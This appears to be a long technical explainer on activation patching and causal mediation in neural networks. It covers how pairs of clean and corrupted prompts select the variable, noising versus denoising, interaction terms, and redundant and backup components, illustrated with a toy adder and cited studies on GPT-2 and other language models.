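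We can average over the variables to get a single number, but we first have to decide how much weight to give each one. H1 mediates 100% of the effect of x1, 100% of the effect of x2 and 0% of the effect of x3. If we weight the three equally, the average is 67%. If nine out of ten changes are to x3, the average is 10%, even though the network is the same.

The average also hides the fact that H1 carries none of the effect of x3. A neuron that carries two thirds of the effect of every input would have the same 67% average. But freezing H1 at its original value would stop the output from responding to x1 and leave its response to x3 unchanged, while freezing the other neuron would reduce the response to all three inputs to a third of its normal strength.

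Averaging over the other inputs while keeping the variable fixed is less risky. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) define average total, direct and indirect effects this way in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*. Their mediators are other input features, not hidden neurons. In their example, a network predicts a person's income, and socioeconomic status affects the prediction partly through education. Averaging removes the dependence on a particular person, but each effect is still defined for one named feature that changes from a baseline value to a new one.

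### The second input in the survey's formula

The survey by Mueller and colleagues gives a formula for the indirect effect that doesn't seem to mention any change in the input. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

**IE = m(V = v | X = x) − m(do(V = v′) | X = x)**

Here m is the number read off the output, V is the neuron, v is its normal value on the input x, and v′ is the value the experimenter gives it. The "do" marks an intervention. Both halves of the formula use the same input, x. Mueller and colleagues also used one input and two values for the neuron in their 2024 preprint.

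The formula subtracts the patched output from the normal one, so its sign is the reverse of the one used so far. The caption of the survey's own diagram subtracts the normal output from the patched one. The order doesn't change the size of the effect, but it can confuse anyone comparing results from different papers.

The missing second input matters more. Suppose we run the adder on (1, 3, 5), so that v is 4, and set v′ to 9. The formula gives 9 − 14 = −5. As we saw when patching the adder, H1 can reach 9 through a change in x1, x2 or both. The 9 could also be H1's average over random digits, in which case the −5 is the result of a mean ablation, not the effect of any particular change in the input.

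The calculation is always the same, and what the result means depends only on where v′ comes from. If we change x3 instead, v′ is 4, the same as v, and the formula gives zero. The formula therefore depends on the input variable, but only through v′.

Mueller and colleagues are aware of this. Their diagram shows the component set to the value it would have had on a second input, x′, and they warn in a footnote that the choice of v′ strongly affects which components appear influential. They leave the details to an appendix because their survey is about the choice of mediator. Readers who take away only the formula could easily miss the point, especially since they use "indirect effect" for both patching and ablation. Writing the quantity as IE(M; x → x′) would show the contrast, though it wouldn't cover ablations with a constant, which have no x′.

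### Stimulus, neuron and behaviour

Neuroscientists face the same problem with far less access to the system they study. *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question* (Jones and Kording, 2019) argues that most of systems neuroscience is about mediation, because researchers want to know how neurons contribute to turning a stimulus into behaviour. They often say that a neuron "represents" or "encodes" a stimulus, which suggests that the rest of the brain uses the information. But most of their experiments only record activity, which can't show this.

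Jones and Kording give a formula for the simplest case. If s is the stimulus, r the recorded activity and b the behaviour, then the effect of r on b is:

**Cov(s, b) / Cov(s, r)**

Cov stands for covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities vary together. The formula divides the covariance of the stimulus and the behaviour by the covariance of the stimulus and the neuron's activity. It works only if the stimulus affects the behaviour through the neuron alone. Researchers usually record a tiny fraction of an animal's neurons, so they can rarely rule out other routes, and Jones and Kording warn that the estimates can then be arbitrarily wrong.

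Suppose a researcher studying the adder can record only H3, which equals x1 − x3 and has no effect on the output. If the three inputs vary independently and by the same amount, the formula gives 1 when x1 is the stimulus, which suggests that raising H3 by 1 would raise the output by 1. It gives −1 when x3 is the stimulus. Both estimates are wrong because the stimulus reaches the output through neurons the researcher didn't record.

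Jones and Kording list four kinds of evidence that together make a claim of mediation more believable:

- The neurons' activity correlates with the stimulus and the behaviour.
- The behaviour disappears when researchers inactivate the neurons.
- The behaviour occurs when researchers activate them.
- The same activity doesn't appear in parallel pathways.

They call such experiments beautiful but rare, and generally not feasible in mammals.

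Inactivation on its own has the same weakness as zero ablation. A person with severe damage to the parts of the brainstem that keep them awake responds to almost nothing. Those parts are necessary for naming a friend in a photograph, but they don't carry the information about whose face it is. Similarly, the neuron H4 always equals 10, but setting it to zero causes the largest drop.

Damage that disables only one ability is more informative. After an injury to the back or underside of the brain, some people can no longer recognise familiar faces, a condition called prosopagnosia. Many of them can still see that they are looking at a face, and can identify the same person by voice. The patient has to say who the person is in both cases, but the injury blocks the effect of the face and leaves the effect of the voice intact. Doctors can discover this only by testing faces and voices separately,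 because if the person shown were always speaking, the patient could rely on the voice and the damage might go unnoticed.

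## How a pair of prompts selects the variable in a language model

A doctor can test faces and voices separately because a photograph contains no voice. The adder's inputs are also easy to test separately, because they have names and we can change x1 without changing x2 or x3. But a prompt is a sequence of tokens, with no labels marking the landmark, the language or the topic. Treating each token as a variable often wouldn't capture the properties that interest researchers, because these can span several tokens, like the name "Angela Merkel", or belong to the whole sentence, like its language.

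Researchers define the variable by pairing a clean prompt with a corrupted one. The variable is whatever differs between the two prompts, and everything they share stays fixed. A neuron that responds only to the shared properties has the same activation in both runs, so its indirect effect is zero.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe patching a component as deleting the information that varies between the prompts and preserving the information that stays constant. An experimenter can therefore study one skill without disturbing, say, general grammar. They compared the methods of seven earlier studies of circuits, the small sets of components that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour, and found that no two were the same. They conclude that the task a circuit must perform to pass a test depends on the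 ablation used, so the circuit's score partly reflects the experimenter's choices.

### Three partners for one sentence

When a model reads "The Colosseum is in", its activations contain several pieces of information. Heimersheim and Nanda list three: the sentence is in English, the landmark is the Colosseum, and the sentence states a fact about a location. Ablating a neuron can spoil the answer by removing any of them. Patching lets the experimenter choose which one to change.

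If the other prompt is again "The Louvre is in", only the landmark changes. Patching then finds the parts of the model that process the landmark and recall facts about it. Patching a neuron that only detects English text has no effect, because both prompts are in English.

If the other prompt is the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", the landmark stays the same and the language changes, so patching finds where the model represents the language. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the model may use the same machinery to recall the fact in both languages, in which case the neurons that had a clear effect with the Louvre prompt could have none here.

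The experimenter also has to measure a different output, such as the difference between the scores for "Roma" and "Rome", because the difference between the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" would depend little on the language. The Italian prompt changes slightly more than the language, since "dentro" means "inside", which is an odd way to say where a building is. It may also split into a different number of tokens than the English prompt, and then she has to decide which tokens correspond.

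The last pair is "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the country of". The landmark and the language are the same, but the answer changes from Rome to Italy. Patching between these prompts finds the part of the model that determines which fact about the Colosseum it recalls.

For this pair, we can predict some of the patching results without running the model. Models such as GPT-2 compute each token's activations from that token and the ones before it. The two prompts are identical until "city" or "country", so every neuron has the same activation at "Colosseum" in both runs. Patching a neuron at that token can't change the output, however much the model relies on that neuron to recognise the landmark.

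### What a pair of prompts can't reveal

Heimersheim and Nanda also compare the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which the model should complete with "Germany" and "America". Patching between them finds components that respond differently to Merkel and Biden. It can't find a component that detects political leaders in general, because both are political leaders.

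It also cannot find a component that only registers that the answer should be a country, because such a component has the same activation on both prompts. Even if its activation differed, it would probably raise the scores for "Germany" and "America" together, leaving the difference between them unchanged. The choice of output therefore hides some components that the choice of prompts does not.

These components may still be essential. Ablating the neuron that detects political leaders, like ablating the one for "dog", might ruin both answers.

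An experimenter could look for a component for political leaders by replacing Merkel with a footballer. This changes the person as well as the occupation, so components that distinguish one individual from another will also show an effect. A component is a reasonable candidate if it responds when a footballer replaces Merkel but not when Biden replaces her. The experimenter would want to try several other people before trusting the result, since the footballer may also differ from Merkel in age, sex and nationality.

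### Who receives the milk

A sentence about two people contains more variables. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object (the person who receives the drink). The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples.

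A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the repeated one and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, components that move information from one token to another. The main groups of heads follow these steps. Some detect the repeated name, others keep the model from copying it, and the last ones copy the remaining name to the output.

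Heimersheim and Nanda use the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Their table of corruptions, with the correct answers added, looks like this:

| Names, in order | Correct answer | What differs from the clean prompt | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| John, Mary … John | Mary | nothing (clean) | – |
| John, Alice … John | Alice | the receiver's name | where the model represents the names |
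| Alice, Mary … Alice | Mary | the giver's name | where the model represents the names |
| Alice, Bob … Alice | Bob | both names | where the model represents the names |
| John, Mary … Mary | John | who gives and who receives | the receiver's name and position |
| Mary, John … Mary | John | the order of the names, and so who gives | the receiver's name but not the position |
| John, Mary … Alice | none | no name repeats | what is specific to the task, such as detecting that a name repeats |
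| Alice, Mary … John | none | no name repeats | the same |
| Alice, Bob … Charlie | none | all the names, and no name repeats | all the relevant components |

"Position" means whether the receiver is named first or second in the opening sentence. In the clean prompt, the receiver is Mary, who is named second. With "John, Mary … Mary", the receiver is John, who is named first, so both the name and the position change. With "Mary, John … Mary", the receiver is also John, but he is named second, so only the name changes.

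Heimersheim and Nanda's label for "Mary, John … Mary" is confusing. They describe the names as changing position while the subject and indirect object stay the same, but Mary has become the subject. "Mary, John … John" would fit the label literally, because Mary comes first but still receives the milk. Their example does fit what they say it traces, since the second person named is the receiver in both prompts.

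The difference between name and position matters for the heads that detect the repeated name. Wang and colleagues report that these heads signal the repetition by writing the repeated name's position. On the clean prompt, "John, Mary … John", the repeated name comes first. Two corruptions change the correct answer from Mary to John. "Mary, John … Mary" keeps the repeated name first, so a head that wrote only this position would have the same output as on the clean prompt and no indirect effect. "John, Mary … Mary" puts the repeated name second, so the head's output changes and patching it could change the answer.

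The heads that copy a name to the output should respond to both corruptions, since both change the name they copy. In practice, a head that carries the position may also carry a little of the name, and its effect would then be small instead of zero.

Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over other sentences, mainly ones with three unrelated names, as in "Alice, Bob … Charlie". They explain that averaging over sentences from the task itself would preserve some of the information they wanted to remove, because every one of those sentences repeats a name. Averaging over sentences with three different names removes that information.

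Even this corruption keeps the grammar the same, and a head that always outputs a name still outputs one. The 26 heads are therefore the ones that affect which name the model chooses, given that it is about to produce a name. Another corruption could reveal different components, or rank the same heads of GPT-2 in a different order.

### "Nobel Peace Prize", one word at a time

Heimersheim and Nanda invent a very small circuit to show what happens when we corrupt one word at a time. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using two components:

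1. An attention head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace".
2. A neuron in the next layer raises the score for "Prize" when it receives both "Nobel" and "Peace".

Suppose first that the corrupted prompt consists of two random words. In noising, patching the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the behaviour. In denoising, only patching the neuron restores it. Patching the head brings back "Nobel", but the neuron needs both words, and the other is still wrong.

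These results show that every part is necessary, but not which part depends on which word. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest adding two narrower corruptions, "X Peace" and "Nobel Y", where X and Y are random words. They don't list the results, but we can work them out from the circuit. In each cell of this table, the first entry is the result of noising and the second the result of denoising:

| Part patched | Two random words | "X Peace" | "Nobel Y" |
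|---|---|---|---|
| head that copies the first word | breaks / no effect | breaks / restores | no effect / no effect |
| embedding of the second word | breaks / no effect | no effect / no effect | breaks / restores |
| neuron | breaks / restores | breaks / restores | breaks / restores |

With "Nobel Y", the head still copies "Nobel", so its output is the same as on the clean prompt and patching it has no effect. With "X Peace", the head copies "X" instead, and patching it has the full effect. The head therefore mediates the effect of the first word but not the second, while the neuron mediates both.

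Denoising also reveals more when the corruption is narrower. When both words were random, denoising the head had no effect. With "X Peace", the second word was already correct, so restoring the head's output was enough to bring back "Prize".

This fits Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to explore a model with small changes to the prompt, which narrow down what each component tracks. Small changes also make denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive, which helps because denoising tends to find too few components and noising too many. To confirm a finished account of a circuit, they recommend prompts that change all its variables. An experimenter who had tried only "Nobel Y" might leave the head out of her account, and further tests with "Nobel Y" would not reveal the mistake.

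### Changing one number at a time

Three studies from 2026 use contrasting pairs of prompts on trained models. All three patch clean activations into the corrupted run. They patch larger units, such as attention heads or all the activations at one token, or one direction within those activations, rather than single neurons. The studies also differ in their models, tasks and measures of success, so we can compare prompt pairs within a study but not percentages across studies.

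Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, come closest to the adder. Many language models solve problems by writing out intermediate steps, a method known as chain-of-thought. In a latent chain-of-thought model, the steps are lists of numbers that the model passes to itself instead of words. Liang and Pan trained such a model to compute with three numbers, x1, x2 and x3:

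- s2 = x1 × x2 + 1
- answer = s2 × x3 + 1

Each step keeps only the remainder after division by 50. With the numbers 3, 4 and 5, s2 is 13 and the answer is 16, the remainder of 66. The model reads the numbers and then a marker that opens the latent part, then produces six latent steps and the answer.

Liang and Pan kept only the examples the model answered correctly. They corrupted one of the numbers by doubling it and again taking the remainder on division by 50. For example, changing x2 from 4 to 8 changes s2 to 25 and the answer to 26. They then ran the model on the corrupted numbers and restored the clean activations at one position and one depth in the network at a time. A recovery of 100% means the patch brought accuracy back to its level on the clean numbers, and 0% means it didn't help.

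With x2 corrupted, restoring the activations at the opening marker after the second layer gave 100% recovery. Recovery in the earlier layers was about 80% at the first latent step and about 70% at the second. Recovery was zero at later latent steps. The general pattern was the same for x1.

When they corrupted x3, recovery was zero at all six latent steps, but restoring the activations at the position where the model gives its answer, again after the second layer, gave 100% recovery. The early latent steps therefore carry the effect of x1 and x2, while x3 affects the answer more directly. We chose the adder's weights by hand, with H1 combining the first two numbers and H2 keeping the third apart, but this model learned a similar division in training.

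Other measurements fit this account. A probe could read s2 at all six latent steps but couldn't read x3 at any of them. At the answer position, it could read x3 with a probability of about 0.85.

The probe could read s2 at the later latent steps, and the model can get s2 from them too, despite the zeros there for x2. This makes them different from H3, which encoded x1 without mediating its effect. When Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from reading any latent step or the markers before and after them, accuracy fell to 3.8%. Unblocking only the third latent step raised it to 94%, and unblocking only the fourth raised it to 80%. Restoring one of the later steps on its own probably fails because the model still reads the wrong s2 from the earlier ones.

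Liang and Pan also paired prompts that have the same x3 but different values of s2, which is a quantity the model has to compute rather than an input. They copied the activations at one position from the second prompt into the run on the first. When they did this at the opening marker, the model gave the second prompt's answer in 90.1% of cases. The figure was 80.1% at the first latent step, 71.5% at the second and 0.5% at the fifth. An experimenter can therefore test a quantity that the model computes, as long as she can find prompts that differ in it but match in everything else that matters.

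With four numbers instead of three, the effects spread over more positions. Restoring the early latent steps helped most when x1 or x2 was wrong. For x3, it helped most to restore the marker that closes the latent part, and for x4, the answer position. Most of the models trained on this longer task appeared to work step by step, but some showed only part of the pattern.

The model has only three layers, and Liang and Pan trained it for this one task, so a large general-purpose model may work differently. They also replaced all the activations at a position together, so we don't know which neurons carried x1 and x2. They counted only whether the final answer was correct, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such measures can miss a component that contributes too little to change the answer. A latent step with 0% recovery may therefore still carry information.

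### Moving the letter or moving the text

In a multiple-choice question, a model has to find the correct option and then give its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, used different pairs of prompts to separate these two steps. They tested two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

In one of their questions, an object is white and the options are (A) white, (B) grey, (C) black and (D) brown. We can make C the correct answer in either of two ways:

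- **Move the letter.** The colours stay where they are, but A and C change places. The list now begins with (C) white, and (A) black is third.
- **Move the text.** The letters stay where they are, but white and black change places. The list now begins with (A) black, and (C) white is third.

The correct answer changes from A to C in both pairs, but white gets a new letter in one and a new place in the list in the other. An experimenter looking only at the output couldn't tell these two changes apart.

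Wong and colleagues patched the activations at the line break after an option. Since the options had moved, they tried matching the clean activations by letter, so that those from option A went to the new option A, and by text, so that those from "white" went to "white". They patched either all the activations at the line break or only the direction in them that a probe had used to predict whether the option was correct.

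They scored each patch by how far it restored the clean answer, where 0 means not at all and 1 means completely. A negative score means the patch moved the model further from the clean answer.

| What they patched | Llama, letter moved | Llama, text moved | Qwen, letter moved | Qwen, text moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all activations, matched by letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| all activations, matched by text | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
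| one direction, matched by letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| one direction, matched by text | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The pairs differ most clearly in the top row. In Llama, patching all the activations by letter restored 94% of the answer when the letter had moved but only 18% when the text had moved. In Qwen, it restored 72% when the letter had moved and 91% when the text had moved. Patching only the single direction worked fairly well by letter and hardly at all by text, with either pair.

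Some of the difference in the top row may come from which line the activations are moved to. In the example with the white object, matching by letter moves the activations from the first line to the third if the letters have changed places, but keeps them on the first line if the text has changed places. We can control for this by comparing only patches that stay on the same line. In Llama, these scored 1.02 when the letter moved and 0.18 when the text moved, so the gap remains. Patches that change lines scored 0.94 and 0.70, in the same order. In Qwen, patches on the same line scored 0.76 and 0.91, and those that change lines scored 0.72 and 0.71. The pair therefore has a clear effect in Llama and a doubtful one in Qwen.

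Wong and colleagues conclude that the activations after an option contain detailed information about its text and a smaller part tied to its letter. They think both models first choose the winning option and only later find its letter. To support this, they trained another probe to identify the winner. After the last option, the probe could identify the winner's place in the list, but it could identify the correct letter only closer to the answer.

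Wong and colleagues patched the part of the activations that this probe used to read the winner. Just after the last option, patching had a negligible effect on the answer for both kinds of pair, even though the probe could already read the winner there. The effect rose sharply only at the opening bracket, the last token before the model gives the letter. They caution that their results come from two fairly small models and one way of laying out the questions.

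### Changing the word, the letter or both

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, studied why language models often miscount the letters in a word. They started from prompts such as "The number of a's in apple is" and corrupted them in three ways:

| What changes | Corrupted prompt | Correct count |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (clean) | a's in "apple" | 1 |
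| the word | a's in "ada" | 2 |
| the letter | p's in "apple" | 2 |
| the word and the letter | p's in "ada" | 0 |

Changing only the word raises the correct count from 1 to 2, and so does changing only the letter, so we can't tell from the answer alone which variable changed. When both change, a component that responds to the word and one that responds to the letter can each have an effect, and we can separate their effects only with pairs that change one variable.

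We can predict one difference from the design of the prompts. The letter comes before the word in all the patching prompts, so the activations at the letter can differ between the two runs if the letter changes, but not if only the word changes. Patching them therefore can't have any effect when only the word changes.

However, Datta and colleagues don't draw separate conclusions about the three pairs, so their study isn't evidence that the word and the letter depend on different components. Their main finding from patching is that no layer of attention heads stands out. Restoring clean activations usually recovered less than 5% of the lost preference for the correct count, and the effects were spread over many layers. In one model, Qwen2.5-3B, a head in the last layer made the preference 10 to 15% worse.

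Datta and colleagues' selection of prompts limits what we can conclude even from these results. The models they tested, which had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, were right about as often as chance. So that patching would have something to restore, they kept only pairs in which the model favoured the correct count on the clean prompt and favoured that count clearly less on the corrupted one. But Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" to almost everything, so most of the clean prompts it gets right are probably ones where the count is 1. For this model, patching may mostly show what strengthens or weakens its tendency to answer "1", whichever part of the prompt changes.

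## How other inputs, backup routes and cancellation change the effect

The adder is linear, so x1's indirect effect through H1 depends only on how much x1 changes. But language models multiply values together and cut them off at thresholds, so the same change in a variable can have a large effect through a neuron on one input and none on another.

### Moderators

In a network with a single hidden neuron, H = x1 + x2, and the output y = x3 × H, the input (1, 3, 5) gives an H of 4 and an output of 20. Raising x1 from 1 to 4 raises H to 7 and the output to 35, so the total effect is 15, and all of it passes through H. Raising x3 from 5 to 6 instead raises the output by 4, to 24. None of this effect passes through H, because H doesn't change.

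x3 determines the size and sign of x1's effect through H. The same rise in x1 has an effect of 18 when x3 is 6, −15 when x3 is −5, and zero when x3 is 0. This makes x3 a moderator, a variable that changes another variable's effect through the neuron. An experimenter who tested x1 only on inputs where x3 is 0 would wrongly conclude that x1 never has an effect through H.

A moderator can also change the share of an effect that passes through a neuron. Suppose the output is x1 + x3 × H, so x1 affects the output both directly and through H. Raising x1 by 3 adds 3 directly and 3 × x3 through H. The share through H is 83% when x3 is 5, half when x3 is 1, and zero when x3 is 0. In a linear network, that share depends only on which variable changes.

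Multiplication also makes zero ablation harder to interpret. In the first network, if we hold H at its normal value of 4, x3 keeps its full effect of 4. If we hold H at zero, x3 has no effect, because the output is zero whatever x3 is. A researcher might conclude that H carries the effect of x3, although H doesn't respond to x3.

Thresholds also create moderators. Let H = max(0, x1 + x2 − 10), which stays at 0 until the sum of the inputs passes 10. When x2 is 3, raising x1 from 1 to 4 takes the sum from 4 to 7, and H stays at 0. When x2 is 9, the same change takes the sum from 10 to 13, and H rises from 0 to 3. Here x2 moderates the effect of x1, even though x2's own effect also passes through H.

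*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in which alcohol appeared to promote infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones. The average effect across all ages could have been close to zero.

To find a moderator, we can make the same change to one variable under several settings of the other inputs. In a language model, this means making one edit, such as replacing "the Colosseum" with "the Louvre", in many different sentences, and looking at both the average result and how much the results vary.

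### The interaction term

So far only one input has changed at a time. Now let (4, 3, 6) be the clean input x and (1, 3, 5) the corrupted input x', so that both x1 and x3 differ. With y = x3 × H, the four runs of a patching experiment give:

| The network runs on | H has its value from | Output |
|---|---|---|
| clean (4, 3, 6) | clean | 6 × 7 = 42 |
| corrupted (1, 3, 5) | corrupted | 5 × 4 = 20 |
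| corrupted (1, 3, 5) | clean (denoising) | 5 × 7 = 35 |
| clean (4, 3, 6) | corrupted (noising) | 6 × 4 = 24 |

Denoising H raises the output by 15, from 20 to 35, but noising H lowers it by 18, from 42 to 24. Both patches move H by 3, but x3 is 5 in one run and 6 in the other. The difference of 3 is the interaction term:

**Interaction = Y(x) − Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x, M(x')) + Y(x')**

Here the interaction is 42 − 35 − 24 + 20 = 3. The total effect of 22 is the sum of 15 from changing H alone, 4 from changing x3 alone, and 3 that arises only when both change. If only x1 differs between the two inputs, noising and denoising both give 15 and the interaction is zero.

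Changing only one variable can still produce an interaction. If the output were x1 × H, x1 would affect it both through H and directly, so raising x1 from 1 to 4 would produce an interaction of 9. Most changes to a prompt are like this, because they affect the output through many components at once.

The term "natural indirect effect" can refer to either quantity. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use it for the noising result, 18 in the example, and call the denoising result, 15, the "pure indirect effect". Pearl defined the natural indirect effect with the cause held at its reference value, so if the corrupted input is the reference, his natural indirect effect is the one they call pure. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain in a footnote that they follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who took the word "pure" from Robins and Greenland.

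The terms "denoising effect" and "noising effect" are clearer because they describe what the experimenter did. Below, both effects are positive when the clean activation raises the output, so the noising effect is the negative of the indirect effect defined earlier.

### How large the interaction can be

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that interactions can affect activation patching at every component of a language model. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Later layers read this total, so they receive a component's output combined with everything that bypassed it.

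Let h be the component's contribution on the clean prompt and r the rest of the total, and let h' and r' be the same quantities on the corrupted prompt. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Noising changes the total from r + h to r + h'.
2. Denoising changes it from r' + h' to r' + h.
3. Both patches therefore change the total by the same amount, but from different starting points.
4. If the later layers are linear between these four points, the starting point doesn't matter and the interaction is zero. If they curve, the two patches can have different effects.

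Using calculus, they write the interaction as the average curvature between the four points, multiplied by the change in the component and the change in everything around it. It follows that:

**|Interaction| ≤ (size of h − h') × (size of r − r') × (greatest curvature)**

In the network that multiplies x3 by H, H changes by 3, x3 changes by 1 and the curvature is 1 everywhere, so the interaction can be at most 3, which is its actual value.

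The bound implies that interactions should be small when the two prompts produce similar activations. To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of GPT-2 small once by noising effect and once by denoising effect. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean they were identical.

| Task and corruption | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| subject–verb agreement, with one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
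| indirect object, with the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| gender bias, based on the work of Vig and colleagues | 0.603 |
| completing a range of years, with the last two digits of the first year replaced by 01 | 0.513 |
| indirect object, with three unrelated names | 0.509 |

The tasks differ in many ways besides the similarity of their prompts, so the best evidence is the two indirect-object rows, which use the same model and task and differ only in the corruption. Agreement was even lower in some larger models, falling to 0.15 for the indirect object task in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 for the range of years in GPT-2 XL.

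These results may also explain why Vig and colleagues saw little sign of the problem in 2020. They found that noising and denoising gave nearly the same effects for attention heads on a set of sentences called Winobias, and assumed there was no interaction. But their corruption changed only a pronoun in those sentences, from "she" to "he".

Researchers can also miss the problem when they test their methods on artificial models. Tracr is a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a network built like a language model. Researchers use these networks to check methods for finding circuits because they already know the right answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 of them and found essentially no interaction in 99. Tracr stores each program variable separately, so the effects mostly add up. A method that works on these networks may still fail on a trained model.

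### What noising and denoising each miss

In the indirect object task, the model has to name the person who receives the drink. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using three unrelated names as the corruption. The output is the score for the right name minus the score for the other name. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and the ranks are out of 144 heads:

| Head | Role | Denoising effect (rank) | Interaction | Noising effect (rank) |
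|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | copies the right name to the output | +2.575 (1) | −2.281 | +0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | copies the right name to the output | +1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L8H6 | keeps the model from copying the repeated name | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 | +1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | helps detect the repeated name | +0.020 (19) | +1.062 | +1.082 (2) |
| L10H7 | lowers the score of the right name | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

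On the corrupted prompt, restoring L9H9 alone (denoising) increases the model's preference for the correct name more than restoring any other head. On the clean prompt, corrupting L9H9 (noising) reduces that preference by only about a ninth as much, because most of the head's contribution is dispensable when the rest of the model is working normally. The effect of L9H6 changes sign, so someone using only noising would conclude that it hurts the model's performance, while someone using only denoising would rank it second.

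L8H6 and L5H5 show the opposite pattern. They help other heads select the right name, so restoring one of them has almost no effect if those other heads are still running on a prompt in which no name repeats. Denoising therefore misses them, but noising ranks them at the top.

L5H5 is one of this circuit's four induction heads, which help track where a repeated name first appeared. When the corrupted prompts use three unrelated names, noising ranks all four among the top 26 heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names instead, all four dropped out of the top 26. We would expect this from the prompts, because the first name is still the one that repeats after the swap, so the output of a head that encodes only that name's position should not change.

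These figures are averages, and the effect on a single prompt can be very different. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs was larger than the magnitude of its mean. Something in the prompts, such as the names or the wording, evidently moderates the effect.

An experimenter can detect an interaction by patching in both directions. She already has the two unpatched outputs, so she needs only one extra patched run per component to calculate the interaction term.

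### Redundant causes

An effect of zero can mislead even when the experimenter has chosen the right variable. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so removing one cause at a time suggests that neither rock broke it.

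This is an OR structure, since either cause is enough. In an AND structure, the effect needs both causes. We saw earlier that noising finds the parts of an AND structure and denoising those of an OR structure. The interaction term tells the two apart. Suppose A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and C is the output:

| C is | Denoising A | Noising A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
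| 1 if both A and B are 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 if either A or B is 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this difference to classify the connections between components of GPT-2 small. They counted a connection as AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and additive if both did. They then checked the labels by removing either one or two connections that led into the same component:

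- For AND connections, removing one did about as much damage as removing two.
- For OR connections, removing one did little damage.
- For additive connections, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one.

The OR connections came almost entirely from components with the same function, as we would expect if the components were backups for each other. The AND connections usually came from components with different functions.

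The classification depends on the threshold the experimenter sets for counting something as an effect. If noising finds many more connections than denoising, some additive connections are labeled AND, so Chen and colleagues kept the two counts about equal. The sign of the interaction term doesn't prove a particular structure either. L10H7's term, for example, is positive because other heads partly offset the harm it does on the clean prompt.

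Mueller pointed out in 2024 that nobody had yet shown that large language models contain simultaneous, fully redundant causes like the two rocks. The effects of components with similar functions often add together, so removing one still has a visible effect. Partial redundancy is easier to find. In the task about ranges of years, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated two early layers of GPT-2 small. Ablating one alone lowered the model's score by 0.374, and ablating the other alone lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the separate drops.

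Removing several components together is the surest test for redundancy, but the number of possible groups grows too quickly to try them all. Mueller therefore also recommends activating components that are normally inactive. Like denoising, this can reveal a cause that is sufficient but not necessary.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. Billy's rock didn't break the bottle, but it would have if Suzy had missed. Philosophers call this preemption, and language models contain well-documented examples of it.

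McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give a simple model of a backup route. A component x normally passes on its input u, and the output is x + f. The backup f is zero when x equals u, and u otherwise. Setting x to zero leaves the output at u, because f becomes u. Setting f to zero also changes nothing, because f is already zero. To see that either component matters, we have to set x to zero while holding f at zero, which brings the output to zero.

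GPT-2 small behaves somewhat like this in the indirect object task. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three heads that copy the right name to the output, including L9H9 and L9H6. The right name's lead over the other name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in every measurement that examines one component at a time in the intact model. To find backups, they measured the effect of removing each head, first from the intact model and then after removing the three main heads. They ranked the heads by how much this effect grew. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

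To rule out the possibility that this only showed which heads matter in a damaged model, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage. The success rate fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. In another test, they removed the three main heads and froze the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs to stop those eight from compensating. The right name's lead fell by a further 0.90, so the eight heads had been compensating for the removal.

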